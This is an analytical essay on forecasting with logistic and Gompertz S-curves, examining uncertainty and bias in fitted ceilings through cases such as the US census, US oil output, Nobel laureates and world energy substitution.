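With more than three readings, some of the errors cancel. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how much this helps by fitting some 35,000 simulated curves. Modis (1992), in *Prediction*, describes the procedure. A program placed points along known S-curves, moved each point by a random amount, and fitted a new curve to see how closely it recovered the original. Debecker and Modis varied the number of points, the size of the errors and how much of the curve the points covered. They left the computer running over a weekend. (Modis gives the number of fits as over 40,000.)

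The results are look-up tables that give the uncertainty of M, α and t0 for a given error per data point, part of the curve covered by the data, and confidence level. Debecker and Modis also give a rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

In his 2007 article, Modis states the same rule with 95% confidence. The 1992 book gives "nine times out of ten", which agrees with the 1994 study, so 90% is the safer figure. At that level, forecasts would miss by more than 20% once in ten times rather than once in twenty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ±20% at 90% confidence corresponds to about ±24% at 95% and ±12% at 68%. Modis warns that forecasters who quote an error without a confidence level usually mean 68%, so "±10%" would be wrong about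 three times in ten.

The rule is hard to apply before the curve has visibly slowed, because the forecaster needs to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. In the three-reading example, growth is 38% complete in year 8 if the estimated ceiling of 68 is right, and 3% complete if the ceiling is 856. A fit that puts the ceiling far too low can therefore appear to satisfy the rule.

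The method can work well late in the curve. At the computer maker Digital, Modis fitted a logistic to 28 quarterly figures for cumulative sales of the VAX 11/750 minicomputer. In 1985 he concluded that the product was near the end of its life. The marketers strongly disagreed and had plans to advertise and repackage it, but sales over the next three years followed his curve. He made the forecast before those sales occurred, but he calls the case a showcase, so it doesn't show how well the method works on average.

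In a 2020 animation, Constance Crozier chose an S-curve, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve by least squares as each new point arrived. The early estimates were very poor. They were still wrong after more than 40 points, when growth was in its steep middle stretch, and they settled on the right curve only when the points began to level off. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) compares the animation with a rule from drug research, where analysts fit similar curves to the effect of a drug: if the data do not reach at least 95% of the maximum effect, the fitted model is poor. Drug researchers can often reach that level by giving a higher dose, but a sales forecaster has to wait until sales reach 95% of the ceiling, when almost no growth is left to forecast.

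### Do fitted ceilings come out too low?

Modis's claim that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling has some independent support. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied nonlinear least-squares fits of the Bass model, which adds buyers who do not imitate anyone to the logistic model. They noticed that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, whichever year that was.

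To see whether this was a coincidence, they refitted the model to data on twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5% and the imitation parameter q fell by 10%. If that relationship held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by over 40%.

These shifts can occur even when the Bass model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien repeated the exercise on simulated data that followed the model exactly and found shifts of about the same size. In realistic conditions the fits could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and the distance still to go to the ceiling. They blame ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information to separate the parameters. More flexible models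 did not help, because for six innovations the extra parameters made the estimates shift more as data arrived.

But the direction of the bias depends on the model, the errors and the fitting method, and is not a mathematical property of S-curves. In the three-reading example, a 5% upward error moves the ceiling by 83 units and a 5% downward error moves it by only 32, so the average over many such errors would be too high.

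A study of rooftop solar panels in Catalonia also found a bias in the other direction. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) fitted a logistic to the cumulative number of household installations from June 2016 to May 2024. The fit gave a ceiling of 118,600 installations (standard error 1,200) and a midpoint at the end of January 2023. They then removed the most recent months one at a time, refitting the curve each time.

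The estimates were stable only if the data extended past the peak in monthly installations, which came about 16 months before the end of the series. With shorter series they drifted, and the estimated ceiling was too high, the opposite of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Callau-Boix and colleagues suggest that the choice of model or algorithm may explain the difference. The timing of growth may also have contributed, because a series that ends while growth is accelerating contains little sign of a ceiling. Installations fell behind the fitted curve in 2021 and ran ahead of it from late 2022, when subsidies were open to households.

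The same study compared estimates from cumulative totals and from monthly figures. The cumulative totals are smooth and gave steadier estimates, but these were slow to reach their final values. The monthly estimates were noisier but appeared to reach their final values sooner. A forecaster who wants an early warning of saturation might therefore fit both series and check whether the estimates disagree.

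Callau-Boix and colleagues conclude that Catalonia is close to saturation, with a ceiling only 6% above the number of installations in May 2024. But their ceiling is for household systems, while the number they compare it with, 112,086, includes systems of all sizes. There were 102,858 household systems, so the ceiling leaves room for 15% growth. Even at the ceiling, household systems would correspond to only about 12% of residential buildings.

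The Catalan data also include one district, the *comarca* of Barcelonès, where growth had not yet peaked. It contains Barcelona and has few houses with their own roofs. Its fitted midpoint is in early 2025, about nine months after the data end. The standard error of its ceiling is about 12%, compared with about 3% or less in 40 of the other 41 districts, where the midpoint had passed. The logistic also fits Barcelonès worst, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than 12%.

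Modis's remedy of keeping the highest reasonable ceiling would have made the forecast worse for a case like household solar before 2023. It also depends heavily on judging which ceilings are reasonable. In the three-reading example, an error of only 10% produces a ceiling of 856, and nothing in the readings rules it out.

### The forecast of American Nobel laureates

Modis also applied his remedy to a forecast that was publicly disputed. In 1988 he fitted a logistic to the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987. The curve fitted the data very well and implied that Americans would win fewer and fewer prizes. Zhang, Golden and Wasil (2024), in *Statistical Framework*, report that it gave about 235 American laureates by the end of 2002; the actual number was 270.

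Golden and Zantek (2004), in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*, fitted the logistic by nonlinear least squares, using several search methods and starting values. They concluded that the 1988 model had predicted too few American prizes.

Modis replied in 2007 that his forecast had been 18% too low after ten years, even though he had corrected for low ceilings, and that he had been unlucky. He pointed out that 18% is within the 95% confidence limit when each data point is uncertain by 10%. According to the figures in Zhang, Golden and Wasil, the forecast for 2002 was 13% below the actual total, which is also within that limit.

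The reply is correct as far as the rule of thumb goes, but the 13% error makes the forecast look better than it was. It is an error in the total since 1901, and Modis already had the laureates up to 1987 in his data. The 35 laureates missing from the forecast all won their prizes in the next 15 years, so the curve fell short by more than two a year. For someone planning, say, the budget of an American research institute, the forecast that mattered was that American prizes would dwindle, and this was wrong in direction as well as size.

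According to Zhang and colleagues, Modis published a revised model in 2011 with linked growth equations for the United States and the rest of the world, in which each side's prizes affect the other's. This model implied that Americans would win about half of all future prizes, whereas the earlier one had forecast a decline. The data before 1988 were the same in both cases.

### Confidence intervals for the ceiling

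A forecaster without look-up tables can calculate a confidence interval by simulation. *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves* (2020) explains how to do this for each future point on the curve with one such method, the bootstrap. The forecaster usually fits the curve to the past data, generates many artificial data sets by adding random errors to the fitted curve, and fits a new curve to each. Each new curve gives an estimate of the ceiling. For a 90% interval, the forecaster discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of these estimates and reports the range of the rest.

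Such an interval can be very lopsided. Suppose that in the three-reading example only the reading in year 8 is uncertain, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5%. The error then has a 90% chance of being between −8.2% and +8.2%, and putting these two values into the formula gives a 90% interval for the ceiling from about 56 to about 374. The true value, 100, is 44 units above the bottom and 274 below the top. The interval for 1/M, the reciprocal of the ceiling, runs from 0.0027 to 0.0180 and is nearly symmetric around the true value of 0.01, because the formula for 1/M is nearly linear in z2.

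If the standard deviation is 7% instead of 5%, the interval has no upper limit. An exponential with no ceiling is then compatible with the readings, so a forecast can justifiably give only a lower limit. A statement such as "100 plus or minus 20%" makes sense only when the data extend far enough up the curve.

Analysts can check a method for calculating intervals by counting how often the intervals contain the true value. Zhang and colleagues did this for the cumulative shares of Nobel prizes won by four groups of countries. They simulated 1,000 samples for each year from 1901 to 2022, fitted two models and calculated 90% intervals. When they fitted a separate logistic curve to each group, the intervals contained North America's true share about 92% of the time. When they used a model in which the four shares compete and always add up to 1, the intervals contained it only 73% of the time,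 so they were too narrow. This check covers the same years as the fits, so it does not measure how often the intervals would contain future shares, which are much harder to predict.

The main weakness of all these intervals is that they depend on growth following the fitted curve. Modis used the look-up tables to put 90% bands around a logistic fit to American GDP per head in current dollars, with data up to 2012. The rule of thumb applied, since the fitted curve was 77.6% complete and the data deviated from it by 7.9% on average. The fitted ceiling was about $63,800. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund for 2013 to 2017 rose above the band, which Modis described as a more optimistic trend than the logistic one.

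GDP per head passed the estimated ceiling of $63,800 by 2019 and is now above $85,000, a third higher. The look-up tables were not at fault, because Debecker and Modis based them on simulated data that scatter randomly around a logistic curve, whereas current-dollar GDP need not level off as long as prices rise.

Solar panels in Catalonia are an even starker example. A small earlier wave stopped in September 2015 at 41 installations of all sizes, before growth began again in 2016. Callau-Boix and colleagues fitted a logistic to this earlier wave too and got a ceiling of 41.8, with a standard error of 0.4. The fit is very good and covers the whole curve, and a 90% interval from it would run from about 41 to 42.5. By May 2024 there were 112,086 installations. The researchers link the pause to a new tax on people who generated their own electricity, which seems to have deterred even exempt households.

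Modis has also run the method backwards, to estimate events that nobody recorded. He fitted a curve to Western voyages of exploration and found that it matched best if about 15 attempts had failed before Columbus, the earliest around 1340. Using the simulations, he put the uncertainty at plus or minus three. That is the uncertainty of a parameter in a fitted curve, and it is not evidence that the voyages took place.

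### A different S-curve gives a different ceiling

Benjamin Gompertz described another S-shaped curve in 1825 in his work on mortality, and forecasters have since used it for products such as consumer durables:

N(t) = M · exp(−exp(−s(t − t0)))

Here s is the rate, M is again the ceiling and t0 is the date of fastest growth. The corresponding growth equation is

dN/dt = sN · ln(M/N)

On a Gompertz curve, the percentage growth rate falls by the same amount each time N doubles, whereas on a logistic curve it falls by the same amount for each unit added to N. The Gompertz rate therefore drops quickly at first and slowly later, so the curve takes a long time to approach its ceiling.

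Growth on a Gompertz curve peaks where the derivative of N · ln(M/N) with respect to N is zero. At that point ln(M/N) = 1, so N = M/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. If growth peaks at a level of 50, a logistic curve therefore implies a ceiling of 100, while a Gompertz curve implies about 136.

Logistic and Gompertz curves give different ceilings even when the data cover all of the growth and contain no errors. Rządkowski (2024), in *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, generated points from a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100,000. The logistic that best matched the curve's bends had a ceiling of 87,959, which is 12% too low. To reproduce the Gompertz curve closely, he had to add two more logistic curves, one of them negative.

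With early data the difference is enormous. The three-reading method also works for the Gompertz curve, with logarithms in place of reciprocals. If y0, y1 and y2 are the natural logarithms of the readings, then

ln M = (y0·y2 − y1²)/(y0 + y2 − 2·y1)

A Gompertz curve fitted to the exact readings from the logistic example in years 4, 6 and 8 has a ceiling of about 12,400, compared with 100 for the logistic. Both curves pass through all three points, so goodness of fit is no basis for choosing between them. The Gompertz ceiling falls to about 1,000 with readings from years 4, 7 and 10, and to 121 with readings from years 4, 10 and 16.

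Experience with similar products can narrow the choice. The growth curve that predicted best in Wagenvoort's 120 historical records grows fastest at about 46% of its ceiling, which is closer to the logistic than to the Gompertz. But this is an average, and a single product may differ from it. Otherwise the forecaster has to wait for more data. In the example, the Gompertz curve through the first three readings gives 55 in year 10 and the logistic gives 50, so a reading with an error of 10% could not reliably separate them. The difference is clear in year 12, when the Gompertz gives 104 and the logistic gives 73, but by then the true curve has completed almost three quarters of its growth.

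## The US population and US oil output: ceilings that later data exceeded

Well-known forecasts of the US population and US oil output were accurate for decades. Then growth picked up again, and both totals passed the forecast ceilings.

### The American census

In 1920 Pearl and Reed published a logistic curve fitted to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give its equation, where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780:

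y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · exp(−0.03133x))

The ceiling is 197 million and the rate is 3.1% a year. The curve reaches its midpoint when 67.32 · exp(−0.03133x) equals 1, where x is the number of years since 1780. Solving for x gives ln(67.32)/0.03133, or about 134 years. The midpoint is therefore 1914, four years after the last count in the data.

The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 (3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million). These years are equally spaced, and putting their counts into the three-reading formula also gives a ceiling of 197.27 million. The other ten counts are all within about 3% of the curve. The table shows later census counts, up to 2000, from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*. The last column gives values from a second curve, which Pearl and colleagues fitted in 1940 to all the counts up to that year.

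| Year | Census (millions) | 1920 curve | Error of 1920 curve | 1940 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +1.6% | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | −0.3% | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | +3.7% | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | −1.8% | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11.2% | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17.4% | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34.4% | 174.3 |

Forty years after its last data point, the 1920 curve was still within 2% of the census. But by 1970 the population had passed the curve's ceiling, and it is now about 340 million, more than 70% above that ceiling.

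The 1940 curve had a lower ceiling, 184 million, because growth had been slow in the 1930s. It fitted the 16 census counts better than the old curve, with a typical error of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million. But its forecast for 1950 was 5% too low, while the old curve's was less than 2% too low. Pearl and colleagues had declined to say which curve would do better.

Errors in the data cannot explain the failure after 1950. With the counts for 1790 and 1850 unchanged, the 1910 count would have to be 107 million, 16% above the real one, for the three-reading formula to give a ceiling of 340 million. The population changed course after the fit. Davis's 1960 paper, *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, attributes the upsurge to more and earlier marriage and to the baby boom. The share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51% in 1940 to 70%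 in 1959. Davis called the 1920 curve's future course "wholly unbelievable". Immigration added to growth in later decades, and *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the excess to the country being an open system.

Yule's rule states that the percentage growth rate of a logistic always falls. US population growth instead rose from 7% in the 1930s to 15% in the 1940s and 18.5% in the 1950s. A forecaster applying the rule in 1950 would have had reason to doubt the old curve, when its error was still under 2%. The rule would not have supplied a new ceiling. A logistic fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, according to Texas A&M, more than twice the ceiling estimated in 1920.

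### Hubbert's method for oil

Each barrel of oil can be pumped out of the ground only once, whereas people can be born indefinitely. Cumulative oil output is the natural quantity to fit with a logistic curve because, unlike annual output, it never falls, and it cannot exceed the recoverable amount. M. King Hubbert, a Shell geologist, used this approach in 1956. According to *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014), his inputs were the date of discovery, past production and an estimate of the total recoverable oil.

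If Q is cumulative output and M is the recoverable total, annual output P is the slope of the logistic curve:

P = dQ/dt = αQ(1 − Q/M)

The graph of P against time is a symmetric bell-shaped curve. When cumulative output is a fraction f of the ceiling, annual output is 4f(1 − f) of its peak. Annual output is at 36% of its peak when a tenth of the oil has been produced, at 75% when a quarter has been produced, and at its peak when half has been produced. It then falls through the same values in reverse.

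Hubbert took the ceiling from geological estimates instead of estimating it from the curve. He used two figures, 150 and 200 billion barrels, which gave peaks in about 1965 and 1970. Output was growing so fast that a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years, so errors in the geological estimates affected the date of the peak much less than the size of the ceiling. If the early part of a logistic is held fixed, raising the ceiling by a third delays the midpoint by ln(4/3)/α, which is 4.8 years at a growth rate of 6% a year.

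US output did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. More than 60 other oil-producing countries have also passed a peak. Output from a single oil field usually rises quickly and then declines over a long tail, but *Exponential growth, energetic Hubbert cycles, and the advancement of technology* argues that adding up thousands of such fields produces a symmetric cycle practically the same as the slope of a logistic curve. The paper, published in 2008, also put the peak of world oil output in 2005 or 2006. UCL's *Peak oil* notes that many forecasters in the early 2000s expected a world peak by 2010. World output has since risen to new records.

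### A second curve for fracked oil

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure so that the oil can flow. Together with horizontal drilling, it made oil in shale profitable on a large scale. American oil and gas output had fallen for decades before the fracking boom of the 2010s took it far above the 1970 peak (Economics from the Top Down, 2026). Cumulative oil output has passed 200 billion barrels, the higher of Hubbert's two ceilings.

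In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) uses government figures on the share of fracked oil to split monthly US output into fracked oil and the rest. He then fits a logistic to the cumulative output of each. His data end in spring 2018, and the article first appeared in a journal in 2019.

For conventional oil he reports an excellent fit to a curve that is 85% complete, with a ceiling uncertain by 2.8% and a midpoint in June 1976, plus or minus three months. But output peaked in 1970, almost six years earlier. Oil from northern Alaska, which began flowing in quantity in 1977, produced a second, lower peak in the 1980s, and a single symmetric bell curve can only average the two. The discrepancy hardly shows in cumulative output over a century, so the close fit and small margins of error are weak evidence of how well the curve describes output in any one year.

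The curve for fracked oil was 30% complete, with a midpoint in February 2021 and a ceiling uncertain by 30% at 95% confidence. Modis's annual forecasts imply a rate of about 0.30 a year and a ceiling of about 40 billion barrels. On this curve, cumulative output should now be about 85% of the ceiling, and annual production should be falling steeply and should practically cease by mid-century.

Modis forecast 2,037 million barrels of fracked oil and 864 million of conventional oil for 2025, or about 7.9 million barrels a day in total. *US August Oil Production Another Record High* (Ovi, 2024) reports that output reached a record 13.4 million barrels a day in August 2024. The official forecast was for about 13.5 million through most of 2025. Output stayed above 13 million that year, so Modis's figure was about 40% too low. Raising his ceiling by 30% and moving the midpoint a year and a half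 later, the limits of his stated uncertainty, gives only about 11.4 million barrels a day if the curve's growth rate is unchanged.

Individual fracked wells decline quickly, but the EIA's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025) reports that new wells generally more than made up for this decline between 2010 and 2024. How long companies can keep this up depends on oil prices and on how much good rock is left. Reynolds (2024), in *U.S. shale oil production and trend estimation*, applied a Hubbert model that accounts for prices and drilling rigs and concluded that shale oil was already at its peak. Total output had been nearly flat for a year before August 2024, so a peak in the 2020s is quite possible. Modis may turn out to be right that fracked oil follows a bell-shaped curve, even though his ceiling was far too low.

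### Adding curves together

Modis could separate the two kinds of oil because government statistics distinguish them. Usually the forecaster has only a total and suspects that it contains two waves. Yule suggested in 1925, in the address that Shulman excerpts, that a population whose percentage growth is rising might be passing from one cycle to another, or might be a mixture of two populations on separate cycles. The usual way to model this is with component logistics, which are two or more logistic curves added together:

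N(t) = M₁ / (1 + exp(−α₁(t − t₁))) + M₂ / (1 + exp(−α₂(t − t₂)))

The sum of two logistic curves has six parameters. A forecaster can fit one curve to the data from before growth resumed, subtract it from the whole series, and fit a second curve to the remainder. A nonlinear least-squares fit then starts from these six values and adjusts them all together. This last step matters because the two waves usually overlap, so the first fit will have absorbed some of the second wave.

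Marchetti and colleagues used two curves for the population of England from 1541 to 1975. The first has a ceiling of 5 million and a midpoint in 1540, and the second adds 48 million with a midpoint in 1892. For Japan they started from a base of 5 million and added two curves, one of 28 million with a midpoint in 1537 and one of 103 million with a midpoint in 1950. The combined ceilings are 53 million for England and 136 million for Japan.

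Neither ceiling has proved a good forecast. England had 56.5 million people at its 2021 census. Japan's population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has fallen since, a decline that a sum of rising logistic curves cannot reproduce.

Marchetti and colleagues fitted US population growth with four logistic waves, which they linked to long cycles of economic expansion. They admitted that other combinations fitted equally well and that the method does not show what will come next. A larger logistic drawn through the midpoints of the four waves gave a ceiling of about 390 million people around 2100. They found the figures plausible but called the exercise "acrobatic".

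Adding another logistic curve can never make the best fit worse, because setting the new curve's ceiling to zero recovers the old fit. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that a second wave exists. Rządkowski reproduced a Gompertz curve, which has no separate waves, with three logistic curves that accounted for 99.98% of the variation in its points.

A good fit to two past waves also gives almost no information about a third. Suppose one wave has a ceiling of 100, a rate of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10, and a second wave differs only in having its midpoint in year 25. In year 16 the first wave has reached 95.3 and the second 1.1. Ordinary errors would hide a difference of about 1%, so a forecaster with data up to that year would reasonably estimate a ceiling of about 100. In year 25 the total is 150. Even a forecaster who noticed the extra 1.1 in year 16 could not tell whether it was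 the start of a wave with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000.

Modis calculates that the best time to introduce a replacement is when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90% complete. This rule is advice for managers, and US oil did not follow it. By his fits, fracked oil reached 3% in about 2009, when conventional oil was only about 80% complete. Nothing in the earlier production figures indicated that date, which depended on drilling costs, oil prices and the skill of a few companies working in shale.

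### A ceiling that grows

With component logistics, each wave grows as if the others did not exist. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, proposed a different model, in which there is a single population and its ceiling rises along an S-curve as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit. The growth equation is the usual one with M now depending on time:

dN/dt = αN(1 − N/M(t))

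M(t) = M₁ + M₂ / (1 + exp(−β(t − tₘ)))

M₁ is the original ceiling, M₂ the amount that the new technology adds, β the rate at which the ceiling rises, and tₘ the midpoint of its rise. Growth almost stops near the old ceiling. When the ceiling rises, the whole existing population starts growing again, so the model doesn't need a second population that starts from almost nothing. Meyer and Ausubel tried the model on England and Japan, with one change of ceiling in each, and concluded that the two cases appeared to verify it.

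Rearranging the growth equation shows where the population stands relative to its moving ceiling. If g is the current percentage growth rate, then

N/M(t) = 1 − g/α

A population that grows by 5% a year with α = 0.5 is at 90% of its current ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling, M(t) = N/(1 − g/α). If α stays at Pearl and Reed's 0.0313, the census counts imply a ceiling of about 164 million in the 1930s and about 360 million in the 1950s. The implied ceiling rose because people were marrying earlier and having more children, not because American farmland and technology had improved enough in twenty years to more than double the number of people the country could support.

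If the forecaster can choose the ceiling M(t) freely, the equation perfectly fits any series whose growth rate stays below α. Meyer and Ausubel avoid this by requiring the ceiling to follow an S-curve, but the forecaster must then estimate three more parameters, M₂, β and tₘ. The data contain no information about them until the ceiling starts to rise.

Moving ceilings can still be useful when they move in a simple way. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) reports that Trappey and Wu (2008) tested a ceiling that rises towards a fixed limit at a steadily falling pace. On 22 series for electronic products, this model performed 70% better than the simple logistic and Gompertz curves when product lives were short. However, it cannot represent an unexpected change like the baby boom. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009)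 makes the ceiling depend on the size of the population some time earlier, so past activity can raise the limit, for example through inventions, or lower it by using up resources.

### Yearly or cumulative figures

Hubbert had a physical reason to fit the logistic to cumulative output. For most other series, choosing between yearly and cumulative figures is a matter of judgement, and the choice can reverse the forecast. Yearly sales eventually level off if they follow a logistic, but they fall towards zero if cumulative sales follow one. They rise at first in both cases, so both curves may fit the early data.

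Modis preferred a cumulative fit for Microsoft's revenue, which put the company near its peak in 2007. Because the bell-shaped curve is symmetric, this fit implied that revenue in 2025 would be about the same as in 1989. Microsoft's revenue was about $0.8 billion in 1989, or under $3 billion after adjusting for inflation, and about $280 billion in 2025. The other fit, in which quarterly revenue levels off, was also wrong, but by much less.

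Modis's test for choosing between the two is whether Microsoft resembles a passing product or a lasting institution. The test is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing much of what the forecast was supposed to predict. Microsoft also kept adding new businesses, such as cloud computing. Modis had allowed for this by making his forecast conditional on the company not changing so much that it became a different "species".

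### Is logistic growth a law of nature?

Modis justifies these forecasts by treating whatever is growing as a species. He regards logistic growth as a natural law and writes that no ecological niche has ever remained incomplete under natural conditions. On this view, a logistic forecast is more reliable than an ordinary fitted curve because the species will go on to fill its niche.

Besides the ability to multiply and a limited niche, the logistic law requires a stable, well-defined species. Modis thinks the Soviet Union was a better-defined species than the United States, because it was isolated and its mix of cultures changed little, while newcomers kept arriving in America. By this standard, Pearl and Reed should not have expected a logistic to work for the American population. But Modis also accepts a good fit over a large part of an S-curve as evidence of logistic growth. Pearl and Reed's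 curve had fitted 120 years of data, almost up to its midpoint, so it met this second standard.

Modis uses "natural conditions" to cover every type of event that occurred during the period of the data. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had done so many times already, so the fitted curve allowed for it. Only something unprecedented, such as a nuclear war, would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast. He describes fracking as a "mutation" that created a new species with its own niche, so in his view the failure of the old curve for total oil output does not count against the law.

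The objection is that this makes the law impossible to refute. Growth that follows the curve confirms the law, while any departure is attributed to a mutation, and the forecaster fits a new curve to the new species. Modis himself wrote in 2007 that "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law". But a law that nothing could violate does not help a forecaster either, because it is consistent with every possible outcome.

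US oil shows how hard it is to apply the definition in advance. Companies had been fracking wells commercially since 1949, within the century of data that Modis used. By his definition, fracking was a natural condition that the curve for total output should have allowed for. What changed after 2008 was its scale and its combination with horizontal drilling. Alaskan oil also came from a new region and required a new pipeline across the state, yet Modis counts it as part of the old species. The most visible difference between Alaskan and fracked oil is that Alaskan oil did not push output far above the curve.

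Pearl and colleagues also made their forecasts conditional, expecting a population to stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions for growth. If evidence of such a change appeared, they would derive a new logistic. When the 1940 count came in below the curve, they wrote that they would not know until the 1950 count whether it marked a new trend. They judged whether conditions had changed by the gap between the count and the curve, and had no separate measure of the conditions. In 1920 Pearl and Reed had been more cautious, writing that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the growth.

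Modis has a reasonable defence. Scientists often keep a law and revise their assumptions when an observation does not fit. In the 1840s, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path. Fracked oil is also a real category rather than one Modis invented to save his curve. The government measures it separately, and its share of output rose along a roughly logistic path until 2018.

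The astronomers' proposal led to a new prediction, which observers confirmed by finding Neptune close to the calculated position. Modis also made a forecast from his new species, but it was about 40% too low for 2025. Companies have since learned to drill much longer horizontal wells and to get more oil from each one. A forecaster could call these improvements another mutation and fit a third curve.

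## World energy since the 1970s: several technologies replacing one another

Oil, coal, natural gas, nuclear power and several smaller sources compete to supply the world's energy, so a forecast for any one of them depends on what happens to the rest. In 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic published a method for markets with several competitors, along with energy forecasts for 2000 and later that can now be checked.

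### Why one pair of curves is not enough

When one technology replaces another, a single logistic curve describes both, because the old technology's market share is whatever the new one has not yet taken. The energy market has rarely had only two competitors. Coal was still replacing wood when oil arrived. Coal's share of world energy peaked in about 1920 (Devezas, LePoire et al., 2008, *Energy scenarios*), then fell as oil and gas took market share. On a logit plot, coal's share therefore rises, bends over and falls, whereas a logistic curve is a straight line. A two-way model fitted to coal and wood in 1900 would have forecast that coal would eventually supply all the world's energy.

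Fitting a separate straight line to the logit of each source's share does not solve the problem when there are three or more sources, because the fitted shares eventually add up to more or less than 100%. With two sources, the shares always add up to 100%, since the logit of 1 − f is the negative of the logit of f.

To keep the shares adding up to 100%, Marchetti and Nakicenovic let one source at a time leave its straight line and take whatever share the others left. In their model, every source grows, saturates and declines. Growth and decline are logistic, and saturation is the curved stretch that joins them. They found that new sources usually stopped the leading one from growing beyond 60 to 70% of the market.

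### The procedure

The forecaster lists the sources in order of arrival, calculates their shares f of total energy and then goes through four steps.

1. Fit a straight line to the logit of each source that is growing or declining steadily.
2. Find the oldest source that is still gaining share, and call it source j. Instead of following its own line, it gets whatever the others leave: fⱼ = 1 − (the sum of all the other shares).
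3. Follow source j's logit, yⱼ = ln(fⱼ/(1 − fⱼ)), as it bends over and starts to fall. When the ratio of its curvature to its slope, yⱼ″/yⱼ′, reaches its lowest value, saturation ends. From that date source j declines along a straight line that starts at its current level and has its current slope.
4. Give the remainder to the next-oldest source, and repeat until the newest source has it or the forecast period ends.

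The rule in step 3 picks the date when source j's path most resembles a logistic decline, which is when the ratio of curvature to slope is lowest. On an exact logistic the slope is constant, so the curvature is zero. Just after the peak, the slope is close to zero but changing quickly, so the ratio is very large. It falls as the decline settles down, and it can rise again when newer sources start to take share from source j faster. Marchetti and Nakicenovic adopted the rule because it matched a number of past substitutions; they did not derive it from a theory of competition.

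### An example with three sources

Suppose an old source has 60% of the market and its logit falls by 0.05 a year, while a new source has 2% and its logit rises by 0.10 a year. A middle source has the other 38% and is still growing, so its share each year is whatever the other two leave.

| Year | Old source | Middle source | New source | y″/y′ of the middle source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | |
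| 10 | 48% | 47% | 5% | |
| 20 | 36% | 51% | 13% | |
| 30 | 25% | 46% | 29% | 0.101 |
| 40 | 17% | 30% | 53% | 0.039 |
| 48 | 12% | 17% | 71% | 0.028 |
| 60 | 7% | 5% | 88% | |
| 70 | 4% | 2% | 94% | |

The middle source peaks at 51% in year 20, when it gains customers from the old source as fast as it loses them to the new one. The ratio reaches its minimum in year 48. If the middle source kept taking the remainder after that, the ratio would rise back to 0.037 by year 55. By year 70 the lines for the other two sources would add up to more than 100%, which would put the middle source's share slightly below zero. The rule prevents this by making the middle source's logit fall by 0.109 a year from year 48, while the new source takes the remainder.

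The other two lines determine the middle source's entire path up to year 48, so the forecaster can predict when it will peak and how high without any data on that source's growth. However, an error in either line carries over to the forecast for the middle source.

### What the method assumes

The procedure allows only one source to saturate at a time. It also assumes that a declining source keeps declining at the same logistic rate, however fast new sources grow. If the new source in the example grew at 0.12 a year instead of 0.10, it would have 43% of the market in year 30 instead of 29%. The old source would still have 25%, so the middle source would have 32% instead of 46%.

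The history of nuclear power was too short to show how fast it would grow, so in their 1979 study Marchetti and Nakicenovic made one projection with nuclear at 6% of world energy in 2000 and another with 10%. Faster nuclear growth took its share almost entirely from natural gas. It made little difference to oil and none to coal, a result they called "very refreshing" after all the argument about whether nuclear power would drive out coal. But coal was already in decline in their model, so its path could not respond to nuclear power, and the result follows from that assumption rather than providing evidence about coal.

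The model also does not predict when a new source will appear. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this mattered little for the world, because a source that takes a century to grow from 1% to 50% of the market has little effect on other sources during its first 50 years. They were more cautious about West Germany, where oil had grown that much in about 25 years.

### The evidence up to 1974

Marchetti and Nakicenovic drew their 300 or so examples from only 60 databases, covering 30 countries, regions and parts of the energy system. Many of these overlap, since the world total includes American coal and Western Europe includes Britain, so the examples are far from independent.

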